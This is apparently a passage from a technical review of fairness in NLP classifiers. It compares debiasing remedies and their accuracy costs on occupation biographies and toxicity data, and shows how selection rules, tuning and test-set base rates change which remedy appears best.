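The more accurate models did not have clearly smaller or larger gaps. The correlation between accuracy and gap was 0.26, or −0.18 without SmolLM2-1.7B, which had by far the smallest gap but was wrong more than 70% of the time. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also found no reliable link between accuracy and fairness among models that grade call-centre staff.

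But a small gap on this measure is not always a good sign, because men and women in the dataset have different occupations. By the base-rate bound, a classifier must get at least 10% of these biographies wrong to predict each occupation equally often for men and women. Changing predictions for women, who make up 46% of the subjects, does this with the fewest errors, so the gap in their true occupations must be about 22 points (0.10 divided by 0.46). A perfect classifier would have that gap too, and 12 of the 16 models are within 4 points of it. TPR gaps would be needed to tell which of them treats men and women in the same occupation most equally.

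The choice also depends on how much the developer values a smaller gap. Kher and colleagues score each model by its accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its gap, so $\lambda$ is the number of points of accuracy a developer would give up to reduce the gap by one point. Gemma2-9B has the best score until $\lambda$ reaches about 2.8, Qwen3-8B is best from there until about 5.1, and SmolLM2-1.7B is best after that.

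A toxicity test of 56 older language models shows the same danger. Of the 2,000 comments, 29.4% were toxic, so a model that never calls anything toxic is right 70.6% of the time and has no demographic parity gap between comments about Black and white people. Four of the models had these exact figures. The most accurate model reached only 72.2%, with a gap of 9.1 points. A developer who put enough weight on demographic parity would therefore have chosen a model that probably detected no toxic comments.

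Running every candidate on every text takes a lot of computation, so Kher and colleagues also tested a program that chooses one model for each new text. It keeps estimates of each model's accuracy and gap, along with their uncertainty. For each text, it randomly draws a plausible value for each model and uses the model with the best draw. It therefore sometimes tries models whose estimates are uncertain, but soon stops using poor ones. When the program selected for accuracy alone, its average accuracy over 50,000 biographies was 0.5 points below that of the best model, compared with 17.8 points below when the models were used in turn. When it selected only for a small gap, the average gap was 2.1 points above the smallest one, compared with 10.4 points above when the models were used in turn. The program optimizes whichever measure the developer chooses, so if that measure is the gap in predicted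 occupations, it will gradually settle on SmolLM2-1.7B.

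## Side-by-side comparisons of accuracy and fairness

Most papers that introduce a remedy use their own data split, base model and rule for when to stop training, so comparing a 10-point reduction in one paper with a 5-point reduction in another doesn't show which remedy is better. A few teams have run several remedies under the same conditions.

### Eight remedies on tweets and biographies

Shen and colleagues tested eight of the 14 remedies in fairlib on two datasets. One is a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, with the author's dialect used as a proxy for race, and the other is Bias in Bios. They averaged five training runs for every remedy except INLP, which they ran once. Their fairness score is 100 minus a summary of the TPR gaps, so 100 means no gap.

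To choose one point on each remedy's trade-off curve, a user of the library can set a minimum for accuracy or fairness, or take the setting closest to the ideal point:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2 + (100-\text{fairness})^2}$$

The ordinary tweet classifier has an accuracy of 72.3% and a fairness score of 61.2, which puts it at a distance of 47.7 from a perfect 100 on both. The best debiasing method for tweets reduces that distance to 26.3.

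The table shows how much each remedy changed accuracy and by how many points it narrowed the TPR gap. The original gap was 38.8 points for the tweets and 14.9 for the biographies.

| Remedy | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap closed | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to balance groups within labels | +3.1 | 26.6 | +1.6 | 5.4 |
| One adversary | +3.3 | 28.1 | −0.6 | 5.6 |
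| Several adversaries, trained to differ | +3.3 | 29.2 | −0.4 | 5.5 |
| The same, with labels shown to the adversaries | +2.7 | 29.7 | −0.3 | 3.9 |
| Resampling within each training batch (FairBatch) | +2.8 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Contrastive training (FairSCL) | +3.4 | 26.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Penalty on loss gaps within labels | +3.0 | 28.0 | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| Repeated linear erasure (INLP) | +1.0 | 24.4 | +0.1 | 3.5 |

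Every remedy made the tweet classifier more accurate. The most likely explanation is that dialect and sentiment were more strongly linked in the training tweets than in the test tweets, so a classifier that relied on dialect made avoidable errors. On the biographies, no remedy lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points, but at least 9 points of the gap remained. Narrowing the gap further lowers accuracy much more. When FairSCL and INLP reduced it to 4 points, accuracy was only about 50%.

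### How tuning and selection change the ranking

The three remedies that closed most of the gap on the biographies had fairness scores of 90.5, 90.6 and 90.7. These scores are too close to rank, since their standard deviations across training runs were between 0.5 and 0.9. INLP is even less stable. Its result after a given number of steps depends so heavily on the random seed that Shen and colleagues reported a single run.

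Four of the debiasing methods, including INLP and the single adversary, did better in fairlib than in the papers that introduced them. Shen and colleagues attribute this to more careful tuning. If a new method beats an older paper's published figures, the improvement may therefore come from better tuning rather than the method itself.

The ranking also depends on the selection rule. By distance to the ideal point, the penalty on loss gaps ranks seventh of eight on the biographies. But after looking at the full curves, Shen and colleagues suggest that it could be the best choice, because it reaches much higher fairness than the others at a similar accuracy. The location of the ideal point can also change the order. On the tweets, the single adversary drops from second place to fourth if the ideal point moves from 100 on both scales to the best accuracy and best fairness that any remedy in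 the table achieved.

In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) tested this by applying seven selection rules to four remedies on Bias in Bios, with groups defined by gender and economic status together. The table gives the distance from the ideal point on the test data, where lower is better.

| Rule for choosing a setting | INLP | One adversary | Several adversaries | Adversary that sees the label |
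|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
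| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four remedies ranks first under at least one rule for comparing them. INLP is the best if the developer picks the most accurate setting and by far the worst if they pick the fairest. Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose measuring the area under the whole accuracy-fairness curve instead, which puts the remedy with several adversaries first (44.5) and INLP last (39.8). The area also counts settings that nobody would use, such as very inaccurate ones. A developer can exclude those, but must then decide what accuracy is acceptable.

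The rule for choosing a remedy's settings can also determine the accuracy loss that a paper reports. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) chose the settings with the smallest gap among those with accuracy above 73.7% on the validation biographies, 2 points below the ordinary classifier's 75.7%. A search like this will often use most of the 2-point allowance, so the reported loss reflects the allowance as much as the remedy.

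Research on images suggests that ordinary training should be tuned as carefully as the fairness methods it is compared with. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat specialised fairness methods on some datasets, and no method was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets, although this technique was not designed to reduce bias. Text has no exact equivalent of cropping or rotating a photograph, so this improvement may not carry over to text classifiers.

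### Biographies with an extreme gender bias

A remedy can improve a fairness score without changing what the classifier relies on. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) built an extreme training set from biographies in five medical occupations, in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. They tested the classifiers on ordinary biographies, which included male nurses and female surgeons.

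Group DRO was compared with three other remedies. The first, neutralising, replaces pronouns, titles and names with neutral ones. The other two penalise overconfidence. One discourages large scores, and the other penalises the classifier when a second network can predict that the classifier will be right. The table gives F1 scores.

| Remedy | Men | Women | Male nurses | Female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
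| None | 45.9 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Neutralising gender | 81.7 | 82.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| Group DRO | 53.5 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Penalty on large scores | 48.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Penalty on predictable success | 45.7 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |

All four remedies narrowed the gap between men and women and raised the score of the worse-off group, but only the classifier trained on neutralised text recognised any male nurses. The penalty on predictable success cut the gap from 11.3 points to 1.8 but left the score for female surgeons unchanged. Group DRO could not raise the score for male nurses because the training data contained none to give weight to.

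Brandl and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. With every remedy except neutralising, "she" counted against "surgeon" and "he" counted against "nurse". With neutralising, the most influential words for "nurse" included "nursing" and "rn" (registered nurse). Pronouns could not be among them because the researchers had neutralised the test biographies too, so the F1 scores are better evidence that the classifier had learned about the work.

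The result was almost the opposite on biographies with their natural gender balance. After neutralising, gender could be recovered from the representation with 65.4% accuracy, down from 93.2%, but the F1 gap grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. The other remedies made gender easier to recover, and only the penalty on large scores clearly narrowed the gap, to 1.0 points. No remedy lowered overall F1 by more than half a point.

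These small gaps are unreliable. On the validation biographies, neutralising had reduced the gap from 4.7 points to 1.0. The validation and test sets contain 1,000 biographies each, and if they resemble the training data, each has only about 19 male nurses. A few of those biographies can reverse the ranking of the remedies.

### One classifier on three test sets

The choice of test data can change how fair the same classifier appears. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a transformer on Bias in Bios and applied nine fairness measures to it on three test sets. They left one test set unchanged, and for the other two they deleted or repeated biographies until each occupation had as many men as women.

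The correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women in an occupation was stable, at 0.78 on the original test set and 0.75 on both balanced ones. But the correlation for gaps in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, went from 0.71 on the original set to −0.89 on the set balanced by deleting biographies and −0.80 on the one balanced by repeating them. A researcher who measured only precision could conclude that the classifier was biased in either direction, depending on the test set.

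Base rates can produce this reversal, because precision (the PPV in Chouldechova's equation) depends on them as well as on the error rates. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of female nurses and 60% of male ones, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. If 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, precision is 82% for women and 55% for men. If 5% of each group are nurses and the error rates stay the same, precision is 68% for women and 86% for men.

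Other measures changed just as much. The total demographic parity gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on both balanced test sets, as expected when base rates are equal. A measure of whether predictions are equally reliable for men and women rose from 1.94 to 9.15 when Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test set by deleting biographies, but fell to 0.74 when they balanced it by repeating them.

Balanced test sets are a good way to compare classifiers because differences in base rates don't affect the result. However, a recruiter who wants to know how reliable a list of candidates will be needs results from data with the real proportions, so it makes sense to report results on both.

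The link between leakage and fairness also depends on the test data. Orgad and Belinkov compared classifiers trained on original, rebalanced and scrubbed biographies. Leakage explained 57% of the variation in one fairness measure when they measured it on biographies, but 2.5% when they measured it on artificial sentences about occupations. They also reviewed 36 papers on gender bias and found that a third measured bias only in a model's internal representations, not in its decisions.

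### Group gaps and swap tests

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) tests whether remedies for gaps between groups also reduce the effect of swapping gendered words, and vice versa. The researchers kept the opening sentence of each biography, with the occupation blanked out, which probably explains the high accuracy. The table gives their results for BERT. Both gaps are differences in true positive rate, in percentage points, summarised as the root mean square across occupations.

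| Remedy | Accuracy | Gap between men and women | Gap after swapping gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Repeating texts from the smaller group | 95.7% | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| Deleting texts from the larger group | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Adding gender-swapped copies | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Repeating texts, then swapped copies | 95.7% | 5.5 | 0.12 |
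| Deleting texts, then swapped copies | 95.1% | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting with swapped copies | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

Reweighting targets the group gap, but it also reduced the swap gap by three quarters. Adding swapped copies almost eliminated the swap gap but reduced the group gap by only 1 point, which is within the variation between runs. Combining the two methods roughly matched the better one on each measure, with no loss of accuracy.

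BERT flagged public comments about men as toxic 2.8 points more often than those about women. Reweighting halved this difference to 1.4 points, but the effect of swapping the gender in a comment rose from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Using gender-swapped copies reduced the swap effect to 0.25 points, but the group difference grew slightly, to 3.0 points. Combining the two methods reduced the group difference to 1.8 points and the swap effect to 0.3 points. The AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 throughout.

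A smaller difference in flagging rates is not necessarily fairer in this dataset. In the training data, 12.1% of comments about men and 10.0% of those about women are toxic, so a perfect classifier would flag comments about men about 2 points more often if the test data are similar. Reweighting reduced the difference below that level. It also reversed the TPR gap, from 2.8 points higher for comments about men to 2.1 points higher for comments about women.

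The two measures can give opposite results about which gender a classifier favours. A word-count classifier recognised female pastors 1.3 points more often than male ones, but changing the gendered words in a pastor's biography from male to female lowered the chance of recognition by 8.8 points. Apart from the gendered words, the women's biographies presumably contained stronger evidence of their occupation, which more than offset the penalty. Whether the classifier is biased against women depends on whether one cares about the outcome for female pastors as a group or about the use of their gender.

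### Choosing a trade-off after seeing the options

People deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness may not know what they prefer until they see the possible results. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) trained one network to generate the weights of a toxicity classifier for any chosen balance between the two. The user looks at the resulting curve of accuracy against fairness and selects a point, without retraining.

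One study used BERT to compare three ways of training for fairness, defined as equal accuracy across groups. The first penalises the difference between the groups' losses, the second penalises that difference within each label, and the third uses an adversary.

| Training method | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, accuracy gap | Comments, accuracy | Comments, accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 5.9 points | 84.7% | 3.9 points |
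| Penalty on the difference between groups | 87.3% | 0.1 points | 84.4% | 0.3 points |
| Penalty within each label | 87.6% | 1.0 points | 84.4% | 1.8 points |
| Adversary | 86.3% | 2.4 points | 83.6% | 1.3 points |

The penalty that matched the fairness measure worked best. It almost closed the gap, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points on the tweets and 0.3 points on the comments. On the tweets, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for African American English and fell by 3.0 points for standard English, the larger group.

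However, equal accuracy is a poor goal for these tweets. Annotators labelled 97% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, so a classifier that marked every one as toxic would be 97% accurate on that dialect. Sap and colleagues found that annotators often misjudged such tweets in the same collection. A user choosing a point on the curve could therefore see good scores for both accuracy and fairness without learning that the labels were often wrong.

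A curve of accuracy against fairness can still show options that a single weighted score would miss. Among the 16 language models that Kher and colleagues scored, Phi3.5-mini never ranks first, whatever weight the developer gives the fairness gap. But no other model beats it on both accuracy and fairness, so a user who saw all the results might reasonably prefer it as a compromise.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the idea to a bank's decisions. It plots the possible decision rules, discards those that another rule beats on both fairness and benefit to the bank, and leaves the rest for stakeholders to discuss. It acknowledges that it offers no principled way to choose among them. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) takes a similar approach and distinguishes judging a rule by its predictions from judging it by its benefits to the different people involved.

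Preferences also depend on the use. In the survey *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants choosing between fairness and accuracy significantly favoured the most accurate option in every scenario except the one about jobs. When the choice was between fairness and protecting the privacy of people in the training data, they put fairness first in the job and prison scenarios. The same setting may therefore not suit both a CV classifier and a spam filter. Applicants and employers may also want different trade-offs, and the survey does not settle whose preferences should count.

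*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library of 33 bias measures and 14 remedies for language models, which makes such comparisons easier to run. The library checks whether a remedy and a measure are compatible with the model, applies the same measures before and after the remedy, and records the settings. It also includes 14 checks on test data and on the tools that score a model's output. Users must still decide which measure matters and make sure that the measurements before and after the remedy use the same texts.

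### The accuracy cost in practice

Moderately reducing TPR gaps usually lowers accuracy only slightly. On biographies, the better remedies closed about a third of the gap while lowering accuracy by less than 1 point, and resampling or reweighting sometimes didn't lower it at all. A biography usually contains plenty of evidence about the person's work, so a classifier can do without much of the gender information. Reducing the gaps can even raise accuracy when a correlation in the training data is weaker in the data the classifier is used on, as probably happened with the tweets.

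In toxicity detection, equalizing accuracy across groups lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points with the best method. Protecting the worst-off group lowered it by 1.5 to 3.7 points in Zhou and Zhu's comparison on public comments. How much these losses matter depends on how many comments a site handles and what happens to the ones it misjudges.

Accuracy falls most when the goal is to remove every trace of gender or to equalise predictions between groups with different base rates. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies lowered occupation accuracy by about 6 to more than 20 points, depending on the method, and demographic parity limits accuracy to about 90% for these biographies. Someone who needs only small TPR gaps would lose accuracy unnecessarily by pursuing either goal.

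Most of these comparisons used models of roughly BERT's size, and prompted language models have been studied less. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the best edit to a model's neurons cut the root mean square TPR gap across occupations in Llama 3.1 from 28.5 to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while prompts were unreliable. On tabular data, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional remedies consistently outperformed prompting a language model and choosing its examples. For a developer with labelled texts, balancing or reweighting the training data of an ordinary classifier is therefore a sensible first attempt. It takes little compute and did well in both fairlib and Chen and colleagues' test on biographies, but each group's errors need to be checked because it reversed the TPR gap on the comments.
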